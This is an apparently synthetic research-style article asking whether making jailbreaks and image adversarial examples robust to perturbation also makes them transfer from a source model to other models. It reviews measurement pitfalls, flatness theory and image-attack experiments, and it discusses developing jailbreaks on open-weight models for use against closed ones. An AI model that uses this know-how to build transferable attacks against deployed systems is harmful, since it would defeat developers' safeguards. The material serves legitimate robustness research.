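# Does making jailbreaks robust to perturbation also make them transfer across models?

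## Surviving changes and working on other models: two properties of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph given to an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifier labels a picture of a washing machine correctly, but after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person hardly notices, it returns a different label. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces attacks of this general kind to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the e-mails. The name came about ten years later, from work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on how small a change is enough to fool a deep neural network.

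The attacker starts from an input x that the model f labels correctly and looks for an x′ that f labels wrongly, keeping the distance between x and x′ within a budget ε. For images, ε often limits how much any pixel's value can change on a scale from 0 to 255. When ε is 16, a viewer notices slight noise at most. An untargeted attack succeeds if f gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose.

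The counterpart for chatbots is a jailbreak, a prompt or other input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a role, and search programs find others. Text changes in discrete steps, whereas pixels vary almost continuously. Success is also harder to establish than a wrong label, because a judge, either a person or a program, has to decide whether the response gave the attacker what the request asked for.

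### Source models and target models

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Such an attacker can calculate how each small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

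Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually keep its weights (the numbers set by training) private, so the model is a black box to outsiders. But an attacker can download an open-weight model, develop an attack with full access to it, and then send the finished attack to the closed system. The model used to develop the attack is the source model, which many papers call the surrogate. The model on which the attacker then tries the unchanged attack is the target model. Transfer is success on a target model that played no part in making the attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed transfer between image classifiers, and NIST lists it as a feasible route from open-weight language models to closed ones. The two models need not be closely related. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives the example of a jailbreak made for a Llama model with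 70 billion parameters that also drew an unsafe response from a model with 125 million.

### Survival, transfer and their neighbours

An attack that works on its source model may still fail if its input changes on the way. A website recompresses an uploaded picture, or a defence swaps a few characters in a prompt before the model reads it. An attack that keeps working after random changes of this sort is a perturbation-robust attack. (Confusingly, many papers also use "perturbation" for the attacker's own alteration.)

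A finished attack x′, built on a source model f, survives a random change T if T(x′) still works on f. It transfers to a target model g if x′ also works on g. Neither property implies the other by definition, though an attacker in the real world often needs both. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gave an early demonstration of both at once. They printed adversarial images and showed them to a phone app that ran a different classifier from the one they had attacked. The app's label changed from right to wrong for several images, but they reported no rate. They also described their photographed attacks as having "transferred" to the combination of camera and classifier, so the terms for the two properties have been used loosely from the start.

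Three other properties are easy to confuse with these. One is strength, which is how reliably and fully an attack works on its source model. Strength is a matter of degree for a language model, because the model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) measures it as a judge's mean score over ten responses.

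A universal attack is one alteration that works on many different images or requests, whereas a transferable attack is one that also works on other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) defines universal attacks as "input-agnostic". The word "universal" misleads most often in news about chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. The institute means that each system had some jailbreak that worked across a range of harmful requests, which doesn't imply that any single jailbreak worked on all the systems.

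"Robust" can also describe a model. A robust model resists attacks, often because its developers trained it on adversarial examples with the correct labels, a method known as adversarial training. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the word for attacks that keep working when an object turns or the light changes. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), whose subtitle describes robust models becoming "better attackers", the word refers to the source model. The two papers therefore concern different links between robustness and transfer.

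### How researchers measure them

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which an attack works, for a stated model and judge. For jailbreaks, it depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and another scored 31%. The first method drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second submitted its only response. If a request draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. In their own experiment, they gave a small Llama 2 chat model 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. They counted a request as a success if any answer passed. The success rate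 was 83%, although many of the requests were fairly innocuous.

Judges add errors of their own. Suppose a judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures. An attack with a true success rate of α will then show, on average, a rate of

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge is too lenient with one system and too strict with the other. Such errors matter more for transfer than for most topics, since every transfer study must score at least two models.

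The most popular measure of transfer on images is the fooling rate, as Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) call it in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*. If P attacks fool the source model, and Q of those also fool the target model, the rate is Q/P. Some papers instead use a joint measure, the share of all attempts that fool both models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) rejects the joint measure because it also depends on the attack's success on the source model. Suppose two methods fool the source in 90% and 30% of attempts, and 40% of each method's successful attacks also fool the target. Both have a fooling rate of 40%, but they score 36% and 12% on the joint measure. A technique that makes attacks survive noise may well change how often they work on the source, so on the joint measure it could seem to help or hurt transfer even if Q/P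 stayed the same.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses yet another base, all the images that the target classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the attack fooled the source. This keeps the target's ordinary mistakes out of the count. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to leave out requests that the target answers without a jailbreak, and there can be many. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues recorded success on 31% to 52% of the same 160 requests, depending on the model, with one try and no jailbreak.

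To measure survival, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate, the share of working attacks that a transformation undoes. An attack works if the model labels the clean image correctly and the attacked image wrongly, and the transformation undoes it if the model labels the attacked image correctly once it is transformed. The survival rate is one minus the destruction rate. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) applies the same measure to attacks built to withstand noise. Under this measure, an attack survives if the transformed image still gets any wrong label. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* uses a stricter standard, the share of 100 transformed views that the classifier still assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A view that gets a wrong label other than the chosen one would count as survival only under the first measure.

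The destruction rate can also mislead when applied to language models, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a jailbreak gets an answer half the time, and we change a few characters in the prompts from its successful runs. Even if the changes have no effect, about half the prompts will fail when rerun, giving a destruction rate of about 50%. Only a control that reruns the unchanged prompts just as often can separate the effect of the changes from the model's randomness.

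### Three questions in one

Whether perturbation-robust attacks are also the ones that transfer can mean three things, and the answers may differ.

One question is whether the two properties are associated, meaning that attacks that survive perturbation transfer more often than the rest. A study can answer this by testing a collection of finished attacks for both properties. This is the easiest study to run, and it requires no control over how the attacks were made.

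Another question is whether making attacks more likely to survive changes causes them to transfer better. To test this, a researcher changes the procedure that produces the attacks so that more of them survive, holds as much else constant as possible, and checks whether transfer also rises. If it does, an attacker could improve transfer by working on survival.

Some defences change an input before the model processes it. A smoothing defence runs the model on several randomly changed copies of an input and combines the results. A purifier filters, compresses or regenerates an image before the model receives it. NIST lists similar measures for chatbots, including paraphrasing the user's prompt. An adaptive attack, one made with knowledge of the defence it must pass, has to survive these changes. Such defences may therefore lead attackers to produce attacks that also work on other models. Even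 if survival does cause transfer, attackers could instead give up or find an attack that works against only one defence. The risk also depends on which other models are considered. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), simple attacks transferred more readily between adversarially trained classifiers than between other pairs.

### An invented example of a common cause

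Robustness to perturbation and transfer can be associated without one causing the other, and the most obvious explanation is that stronger attacks do better at both. In an invented example, 100 attacks are strong and 100 are weak. After a perturbation, 80 of the strong attacks and 20 of the weak ones still work. Strong attacks transfer 40% of the time and weak ones 10%, whether or not they survived the perturbation. Overall, the survivors transfer 34% of the time and the rest 16%, even though surviving has no effect on transfer.

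| Invented attacks | Survivors | Survivors that transfer | Non-survivors | Non-survivors that transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 strong | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 100 weak | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

Attacks that survive changes transfer 34% of the time and the rest 16% (bottom row), but survival does not cause transfer. The gap arises because most survivors are strong, and strong attacks transfer more often. Among attacks of equal strength, the gap disappears. Hardening a weak attack against noise without making it stronger would therefore leave its transfer rate at 10%.

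Even in this toy case, a defence has mixed effects. Without one, 50 of the 200 attacks transfer, or 25%. A defence that stops every non-survivor leaves 100 attacks, of which 34 transfer, so fewer attacks get through but a larger share of them transfer. If the attackers respond by making another 200 attacks of the same mix, they will have 200 survivors, of which 68 transfer. That is more than the original 50, but it takes twice the effort. Survival still doesn't cause transfer here. The share that transfers rises because the defence filters the attacks by strength.

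Strength does not always help real attacks survive, as it did in the invented example. Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial images made by several methods with ε at 16. The most effective method before printing cut the classifier's accuracy to 1%, but photographing undid 72% of its successful attacks. A cruder one-step method left accuracy at 36%, and photographing undid only 12.5% of its successes. They also compared randomly chosen images with images on which the classifier had been at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. For a method that alters the image in many small steps, photographing undid 40% of successes on the random images and 60% on the confident ones. For the one-step method, the share fell from 12.5% to 5%. Each figure rests on 102 images or fewer, so no single gap is strong evidence, but the rise and the fall both held at all four sizes of alteration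 they tried. They attribute this to many-step methods reaching high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera wipes out. If strength makes attacks less likely to survive but more likely to transfer, survivors could transfer less often than the rest even if survival itself helped transfer, and the raw comparison would mislead in the opposite direction from the invented example.

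## Theory: why the two properties might go together, and when they need not

Two classifiers that both label photographs accurately must agree about most photographs, even if their designs differ. The target model is therefore something like a perturbed copy of the source model. If an attack stops working when a few pixels change, it may rely on a quirk of the source that the target probably lacks. An attack that still works after random pixel changes may also work after a change of model. This is the main theoretical reason to expect perturbation-robust attacks to transfer, but it assumes that swapping models resembles adding noise to the input, which is sometimes a poor assumption.

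### Searching for attacks that tolerate noise

An ordinary attack on an image classifier looks for the altered image x′ that makes the source model's loss J as large as possible. The loss is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* replaces J(x′) with its average over noisy copies of the image:

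maximise E[J(x′ + ξ)] over all x′ within distance ε of the original image x.

The noise ξ is independent for each pixel value and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and E denotes the average over the noise. At each step, the search calculates the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) for several noisy copies of the image and moves the image according to the average gradient.

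The paper argues that two accurate models should have similar losses on a large scale, but that each loss also has small fluctuations of its own. A search that uses the source model's raw gradient partly follows these fluctuations, which the target doesn't share. Averaging the gradient over noise should help transfer because it cancels much of the fluctuation and leaves the slope that the models share.

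Two checks support this. Across 5,000 images, the source's averaged gradient was closer in direction to the target's gradient than the source's raw gradient was, and averaging over more noisy copies brought it closer still. The second check, on a single image, split the source's raw gradient into a part along the averaged gradient and a part perpendicular to it. A small change along either part fooled the source. A small change along the averaged gradient also fooled the target, but even a large change along the perpendicular part, to which only the source was sensitive, had no effect on the target.

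An attacker who kept demanding tolerance to more noise would at some point lose transfer. The noise has to be large enough for averaging to remove the ripples, but not so large that it also blurs the shared slope. The best σ was about 15 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale for one source model and about 20 for another.

For a jailbreak, the average could be taken over random character swaps or paraphrases. The argument is weaker for text, because a language model processes text in chunks called tokens, and changing one letter can split a word into different tokens. A small edit may therefore not be a small change to the model's input. The mathematical results below are about image classifiers.

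### Flat regions and the analogy with training

Averaging over noise steers the search towards flat regions, where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. The interest in flatness comes from research on training, where many studies have found that a network does better on new data if its training loss barely changes when its weights shift slightly. Attack researchers apply the same idea to the image, which has to work on unseen models just as a network's weights have to work on unseen images. The source models correspond to the training data, and an attack that works only on them has overfitted.

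For some years the link between flatness and transfer rested only on an analogy. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reported experimental support for it, but acknowledged that a theoretical analysis was still missing.

Researchers also define flatness in different ways. Some use the worst loss in a neighbourhood of the attack, and others use the size of the gradient there. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, look for neighbourhoods where the loss is high on average and varies little. They prove that their objective reduces to a worst-loss method or a gradient method under particular conditions. The gradient is relevant because the loss is nearly linear within a very small neighbourhood, so the amount it varies is proportional to the size of the gradient.

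However, robustness to random noise on average is a much weaker property than robustness to the worst small change. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 numbers. If the loss were linear in those numbers, the most damaging change would move it about √268,203 ≈ 518 times as far as typical random noise of the same overall length, because nearly all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the loss.

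### An example with linear models

The smallest case where slack can help or fail has inputs of two numbers. An attack (a, b) adds a to the first number and b to the second. A linear model with weights (w₁, w₂) gives the attack a score of w₁a + w₂b, and the attack works if the score is at least 1. The source model's weights are (0.6, 0.8), so the attacks (0, 2) and (0, 1.5) both work, with scores of 1.6 and 1.2.

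If we add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each number, the score also shifts by a normal amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the squares of the weights sum to 1. The attack (0, 2) scores 0.6 above the threshold, or 1.2 standard deviations, so it survives about 88% of the time. The attack (0, 1.5) scores 0.2 above it and survives about 66% of the time.

| Attack | Score on the source (0.6, 0.8) | Survives noise | Score on target A (0.8, 0.6) | Score on target B (0.8, −0.6) |
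| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 2) | 1.6 | 88% | 1.2, works | −1.2, fails |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.2 | 66% | 0.9, fails | −0.9, fails |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | 98% | 1.92, works | 0, fails |
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | 66% | 1.6, works | 1.6, works |

Target A behaves like a disturbed copy of the source. Moving to A reduces the margin of attack (0, 2) by 0.4 points, from 0.6 to 0.2, so the attack still works. It reduces the margin of (0, 1.5) by only 0.3 points, but that margin was just 0.2, so the attack fails. Of these two attacks, only the one that survives noise more often transfers.

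A larger margin on the source helps an attack transfer only where the source and target respond in the same way. Increasing the second number raises the score on the source but lowers it on target B. The attack (0, 2) therefore scores below zero on B, 2.8 points lower than on the source, or 5.6 standard deviations of the noise. Even (1.2, 1.6), which survives noise better than any other attack of its length, scores zero on B. The only attack in the table that works on B is (2, 0), which survives noise no more often than (0, 1.5). It works because all three models give the first number a positive weight.

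The example also shows that equally flat attacks can survive at different rates. All four attacks are equally flat because a move of a given length can lower the source's score by the same amount wherever it starts. Their survival rates differ because their starting scores are different distances above the threshold. Averaging over noise would not lead to a different attack either, since the average of a linear score under zero-mean noise is the score itself. If smoothing improves real attacks, the improvement must come from nonlinearity in real models.

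### A bound on how often an attack fails elsewhere

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, turned the analogy with training into a theorem. They imagine that the attacker draws K source models at random from one family of models, and that the targets come from another family. Failure is a loss between 0 and 1 in the simplest version of their result, where 0 means that the attack fully succeeds. That version says that, with high probability over the draw of source models,

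average failure on the targets ≤ average failure on the K source models + sharpness + discrepancy + C.

The first term on the right is the attack's average failure on the source models. Sharpness is the largest increase in that failure when the attacked image moves by up to ρ. Together, the two terms equal the worst average failure on the source models anywhere in the neighbourhood. Their sum is small only if the attack works well at every nearby point, so a flat region where the attack fails has no value under the theorem. In the linear example, working well at every nearby point corresponds to having enough margin.

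The discrepancy considers only attacks whose average failure on the source family of models is at most some limit r. It is the largest gap between any such attack's average failure on the source family and on the target family. Because only attacks that work well on the sources count, the families may differ greatly in other ways without raising the discrepancy. In the linear example, target B would produce a large discrepancy and target A a much smaller one. Other versions of the theorem give the discrepancy less weight but add a penalty that grows with r. The attacker can't calculate the discrepancy in any version, because doing so requires the target models.

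The confidence term C covers the risk that K models give a misleading picture of their family:

C = √( [ (d/2) · ln(1 + (γ²/ρ²) · (1 + √(ln K / d))²) + ln(K/q) + s ] / (2(K − 1)) ).

In this formula, d is the number of values in the image, γ limits the size of the attack, q is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and s is a remainder that grows slowly. C shrinks as the attacker adds source models and grows with the size of the image.

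For images of realistic size, C is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Failure can never exceed 1, so any ceiling above 1 holds for every attack. Zheng and colleagues used 200 source models and images with 268,203 values, which makes C about 15 if the neighbourhood is as wide as the attack is long. In their experiments the neighbourhood was only an eighth as wide, which makes C about 38. (They define γ as a limit on each pixel but treat it in the proof as a limit on the attack's overall length. Both figures use overall length throughout.) Even with the wider neighbourhood, the attacker would need about 47,000 independent source models to bring C down to 1. Zheng and colleagues note in the proof that the bound "holds trivially" when a closely related quantity is larger than r, as it is at these settings.

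The assumptions are also demanding. The paper assumes, without proving it, that adding Gaussian noise to the attack does not, on average, make it work better on the source family. This is plausible for an attack near its optimum. The theorem also treats the source models as independent draws, but the 200 models in the experiments were snapshots from five training runs, 40 from each, and neighbouring snapshots of a run are much alike. The bound concerns average failure over a family of targets, so a particular target could still resist the attack.

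For the link between survival and transfer, it matters more that sharpness enters the proof only in the step from the K source models to the family they came from. If the attacker knew the average failure over that family, the sharpness and confidence terms would disappear, leaving only that average plus the discrepancy. The theorem therefore supports the claim that flat attacks carry over to other models of the same kind, but it doesn't show that flatness helps an attack transfer to a different kind. A sharp attack may also transfer well, because sharpness raises the upper bound on failure and not necessarily failure itself. Zheng and colleagues do expect flatness to help across kinds, but their reason is intuitive. They think an attack that sits in a flat region on many varied source models is likely to sit in one on an unseen target too.

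They also say that flatness alone is not enough, and their experiments support this. Leaving out the sharpness penalty lowered the average success rate over 31 targets from 46.1% to 43.6%. Removing normally trained convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, from the source models lowered the success rate on targets of that type by 32.5 percentage points. For three other types of model, the same test lowered it by between 1.2 and 7.4 points. The choice of source models can matter far more than the flatness of the attack, though it doesn't always.

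### When a flat region misleads

Flatness close to an attack is weak evidence of flatness a little further away. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (November 2025) use the term "deceptive flatness" for regions that look flat around an attack but have steep changes in loss close by. An attack in such a region passes a test with small perturbations but fails when a new model shifts the loss by more than the test did. They suggest that these regions arise from unstable training of the source model or from losses that level off.

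The second cause is easy to reproduce with the linear models above. If we replace the score with a loss that is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, the gradient is zero at all four attacks in the table, so by that measure they are perfectly flat. Yet their chances of surviving the noise range from 66% to 98%, because some are much closer to the edge than others.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two measures of flatness. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in an attack's effectiveness within a given radius. First-order flatness is that radius multiplied by the steepest gradient within it. A steep drop inside the radius would show up in both measures, but a search program samples only a few points and can miss it. The drop may also lie just outside a radius that is too small. To address this, Zhang and colleagues propose penalising a weighted average of the two measures.

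They also derive a bound. Within the radius, an attack's effectiveness cannot fall by more than the zeroth-order measure, by definition, or by more than the first-order measure, since the fall over a distance is at most the distance times the steepest slope (if distance and slope use the usual Euclidean length). It therefore cannot fall by more than any weighted average of the two. Adding the largest difference between the source's and the target's losses gives a limit on the attack's average loss on the target. But the zeroth-order measure is never larger than the first-order one, so the bound is tightest with the zeroth-order measure alone, and the theorem gives no reason to mix the two. The attacker again doesn't know the difference between the source's and the target's losses.

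The experimental evidence for deceptive flatness is at most suggestive. Attacks made with the new method on one classifier, Inception-v3, fooled a related one, Inception-v4, 95.2% of the time, against 90.5% for an earlier method that penalises steep gradients. But the new method also samples nearby inputs differently and adds further gradients to each step, so the gain may have little to do with escaping deceptively flat regions. Regardless of these results, a destruction rate under mild noise measures robustness only up to that noise level, and transfer to another model may require more.

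### Attacks that transfer because models share features

Attack (2, 0) in the linear example transferred with little margin because every model responded to its direction. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for such shared directions in trained models. They estimated that the independent directions around an input that lead to successful attacks span a space of about 25 dimensions. Two different models shared a significant fraction of this space. An attack in the shared part fools both models, whatever its margin on the source model. They also constructed cases in which attacks do not transfer, so even models that perform the same task need not share these directions.

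*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* argues that similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because similarity is mutual and transfer often isn't. In its tests, 58.7% of multi-step attacks made on a DenseNet classifier fooled a VGG classifier, but only 15.9% of those made on the VGG classifier fooled the DenseNet. This objection holds against any single score for how alike two models are, but it has less force against shared directions, because a search on one model may tend to find the shared part of the space while a search on the other tends to find directions specific to that model. The discrepancy in the bound of Zheng and colleagues can also depend on which model is the source, since it covers only attacks that work on the sources.

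In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a reason why attacks transfer between models. They define a feature as any pattern in the input that a model can turn into a number, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. Some useful features are robust, meaning that the correlation persists even under the worst small change an attacker can make to the image. Others are fragile (the paper's term is "non-robust"), and an attacker can reverse them with changes that people hardly notice. Training rewards accuracy, so a model learns both kinds. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn many of the same fragile features, so an attack that reverses those features on one model will also reverse them on the other.

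Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain real features. They gave each training image a random new label and altered the image slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it that label. To a person, almost all the resulting images looked mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels, so the classifier must have learned from the small alterations. They also found that model designs that learned more from such alterations were more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the model that produced the alterations.

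This makes transfer weaker evidence of slack. If two models rely on the same fragile feature, an attack that barely reverses it on the source may still work on the target, as (2, 0) did. Transfer then depends on what the models have learned, and the attack need not survive noise well. The account also suggests that changing which features the source relies on, for instance by making it robust, should change how well its attacks transfer. A related idea is that jailbreaks transfer between language models whose internal representations are similar.

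Attacks on fragile features need not be fragile under random noise, however. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature fragile if a deliberately chosen change can reverse it. An attack can add up tiny contributions from thousands of pixels, all pushing the same way, while random noise pushes pixels in different directions and mostly cancels out. Such an attack could survive a good deal of noise and still fail after compression, which discards fine detail throughout the image. Whether it counts as perturbation-robust therefore depends on which perturbation the researcher applies.

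## Experiments that make image attacks survive noise and transformations

One way to test whether surviving noise and transformations makes an attack transfer is to keep the source and target models fixed and change only the search that produces the attack. The results are hard to interpret if the new search also makes the attacks stronger, lets them change the image more or uses more computation.

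### Averaging over noise

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* contains the earliest direct statement of the link. Its main experiment compared an ordinary many-step attack with one that averages each gradient over noisy copies of the image. It used 5,000 photographs that every model in the comparison labelled correctly, taken from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Neither attack could change any pixel value by more than 15 on the 0-to-255 scale. Both calculated 100 gradients per image. The ordinary attack used one gradient for each of 100 small steps, while the other took five larger steps and averaged 20 gradients at each.

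Averaging raised transfer in all 20 pairings of source and target. The share of attacks made on DenseNet-121 that fooled ResNet-152, a network of a different design, rose from 50.1% to 80.6%. The share of attacks made on VGG-13 that fooled ResNet-152 rose from 14.3% to 33.5%. The smallest gains, of 4 to 6 percentage points, were between two VGG networks, where the ordinary attack already transferred more than 90% of the time.

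The two attacks also differed in step size, but this probably doesn't explain the gain. For two of the pairings, the study reports results for the ordinary attack with five large steps (on another sample of images), which transferred less than the version with 100 small steps. Averaging helped even when the attack took a single step. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, one-step attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time with the raw gradient and 66.7% with an average of 20 gradients. Extra gradients can help a one-step attack only if they are computed at different points.

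Averaging barely helped when the source model was inaccurate. LeNet, a small network that labelled only 76.9% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, produced attacks that fooled a more accurate network 30.8% of the time without averaging and 31.7% with it. Between two accurate networks on the same pictures, averaging raised the rate from 85.9% to 97.6%. Averaging can't create a slope that the source and target don't share, and the study suggests that LeNet had learned the data too poorly for its class boundaries to match those of the accurate networks.

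The study then rotated, blurred and compressed the finished attacks and added noise to them. The noise-averaged attacks had much lower destruction rates under all four changes, although the search that produced them had used only noise. The attacks were generated on DenseNet-121 with ResNet-34 as the target, so the rates apparently measure survival on the target. They are weaker evidence about survival on the source, but a real attacker needs attacks that both transfer and survive changes to the image. The study concludes that attacks robust at least to Gaussian noise tend to transfer better, and proposes testing whether robustness to other transformations has the same effect.

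### From printed objects to random resizing

A more general method already existed, for a different purpose. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* introduced expectation over transformation to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. The attacker picks a range of transformations T, such as rotations, changes of light and camera noise, and a wrong class y, and then looks for the altered input x′ that solves

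maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] while keeping E[d(t(x′), t(x))] below a limit.

Here t is a transformation drawn at random from T, P is the probability the classifier gives to class y, and d is a distance that roughly follows human perception. The limit applies to the difference a viewer would see after the transformation. Averaging over Gaussian noise is nearly the special case where every t adds such noise.

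The method worked well on the classifier it attacked, Inception-v3. The researchers altered 1,000 photographs and tried each under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, 96.4% of the transformed copies got the attacker's chosen label. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects the average was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and labelled it correctly in ten.

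The researchers used only one classifier, so these results don't show whether attacks that survive more changes also transfer better to other models. Surviving a wider range of changes generally required a larger alteration to the image. A larger alteration may fool more models for reasons unrelated to survival, so most of the later studies set a fixed limit on how much the attack can alter any pixel.

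Researchers soon used similar transformations to improve transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) recounts that many-step attacks tended to overfit their source model, and that one remedy was to randomly resize and pad the image before each step. Other researchers later added noise, compression and geometric distortion.

*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) compares the momentum attack, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next, with and without random resizing. Without resizing, attacks made on a ResNet-50 classifier fooled that classifier 94.9% of the time and eight other classifiers 28.2% of the time on average. With resizing, success on the ResNet-50 fell to 92.7%, but average transfer rose to 45.6%, with gains on all eight targets. Neither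 extra gradients nor greater success on the source can explain the improvement, because resizing needs only one gradient per step and success on the source fell.

Designing the attack to tolerate shifts of the whole attacked image helped much less. In the same tests, this attack transferred 29.6% of the time, barely above the baseline, and its success on the source fell to 82.8%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* reports a similarly small benefit on ordinary targets with Inception-v3 as the source. The shifting attack did about as well as the momentum attack on three ordinary targets (48.9% against 48.6%) and better on three adversarially trained ones (26.9% against 18.5%). The poor result on ordinary targets is probably because common image classifiers already respond in much the same way when a picture moves by a few pixels, so an attack would need little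 change to tolerate such a shift.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines when resizing helps and when it hurts, and relates the difference to how robust the source model is.

### Searching for flat regions

Other experiments optimize for flatness directly. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* adds a penalty for large gradients near the attack. In its simplest test, the penalty raised average success on seven target models by 5.3 percentage points for a plain multi-step attack and by 7.2 points for the momentum attack.

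Calculating the penalty exactly took about nine times as long as the plain attack, so the study uses an approximation. The search takes the gradient at a random point near the attack, moves one step downhill from there, takes the gradient again and mixes the two. An equal mix gave the best transfer. In practice, this search also averages gradients from neighbouring points, much as the noise-averaging attack does, so the two lines of work are less independent than their different terms suggest.

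The full version uses 20 random neighbours at each step. It transferred 90.6% of the time from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, against 51.0% for the momentum attack, and both attacks fooled Inception-v3 on every image. The full version also used more computation, calculating 40 gradients per step against the momentum attack's one. Computation can't fully explain the difference, though, because an older method that repeatedly searches for the worst nearby point used more than 3,000 gradients per image, against 400 for the full version, and transferred 84.5% of the time.

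Transfer to ordinary models peaked with a wide neighbourhood, in which the random neighbours could differ from the attack by three times as much per pixel as the attack could differ from the original photograph. The best width was even larger for adversarially trained targets, but transfer to every target fell beyond 4.5 times. Tolerance to mild noise may therefore not be enough for transfer, as the work on deceptive flatness suggested.

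The study illustrates the flatness of its attacks with plots of the loss around two images. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) measured flatness and transfer and found a very strong rank correlation between them. Every attack in that test fooled its source model, so the correlation can't be due to attacks that failed on the source. The standard deviation of the loss near an attack predicted transfer better than the slope did. These figures are averages over many images and targets, so they apparently show only that methods which produce flatter attacks transfer better, and not that the flatter of two attacks made by the same method is more likely to transfer.

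### Survival, flatness and transfer in one experiment

Liu and Wang provide the most informative measurements for this question because they recorded survival, flatness and transfer for the same attacks. They noticed that an attack often fails if the alteration moves by a few pixels while the photograph underneath stays in place. Their measure of survival, which they call local invariance, is the share of such shifts after which the attack still changes the source model's label. Shifts of up to six pixels in each direction give 169 positions, including the original. This is a harder test than moving the whole attacked picture, because the alteration then covers different parts of the photograph.

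They then modified five existing attacks to average the gradient over 30 randomly shifted copies of the alteration at each step of the search. The table shows each attack before and after this change. Their published averages include the source model, so the last column averages only the other models.

| Attack | Success on source | Share of shifts survived | Variation of loss nearby | Average transfer to eight other models |
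| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum | 94.9% → 97.0% | 0.24 → 0.41 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 28.2% → 41.6% |
| Shuffled and rotated blocks | 98.6% → 99.2% | 0.55 → 0.92 | 2.75 → 2.53 | 81.9% → 90.0% |
| Modified gradient calculation | 89.9% → 93.0% | 0.36 → 0.56 | 2.08 → 1.84 | 67.2% → 74.5% |
| Changes to internal features | 90.0% → 93.2% | 0.15 → 0.34 | 2.94 → 2.88 | 25.4% → 38.3% |
| Attack made on a vision transformer | 98.2% → 96.8% | 0.30 → 0.42 | 2.67 → 2.28 | 51.2% → 60.0% |

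In every row, survival and transfer both rose and the loss became flatter. In the last row, this happened even though success on the source model fell. The five original attacks also rank in the same order by survival as by transfer. This suggests a link, but five attacks is a small sample, and one of them used a different source model.

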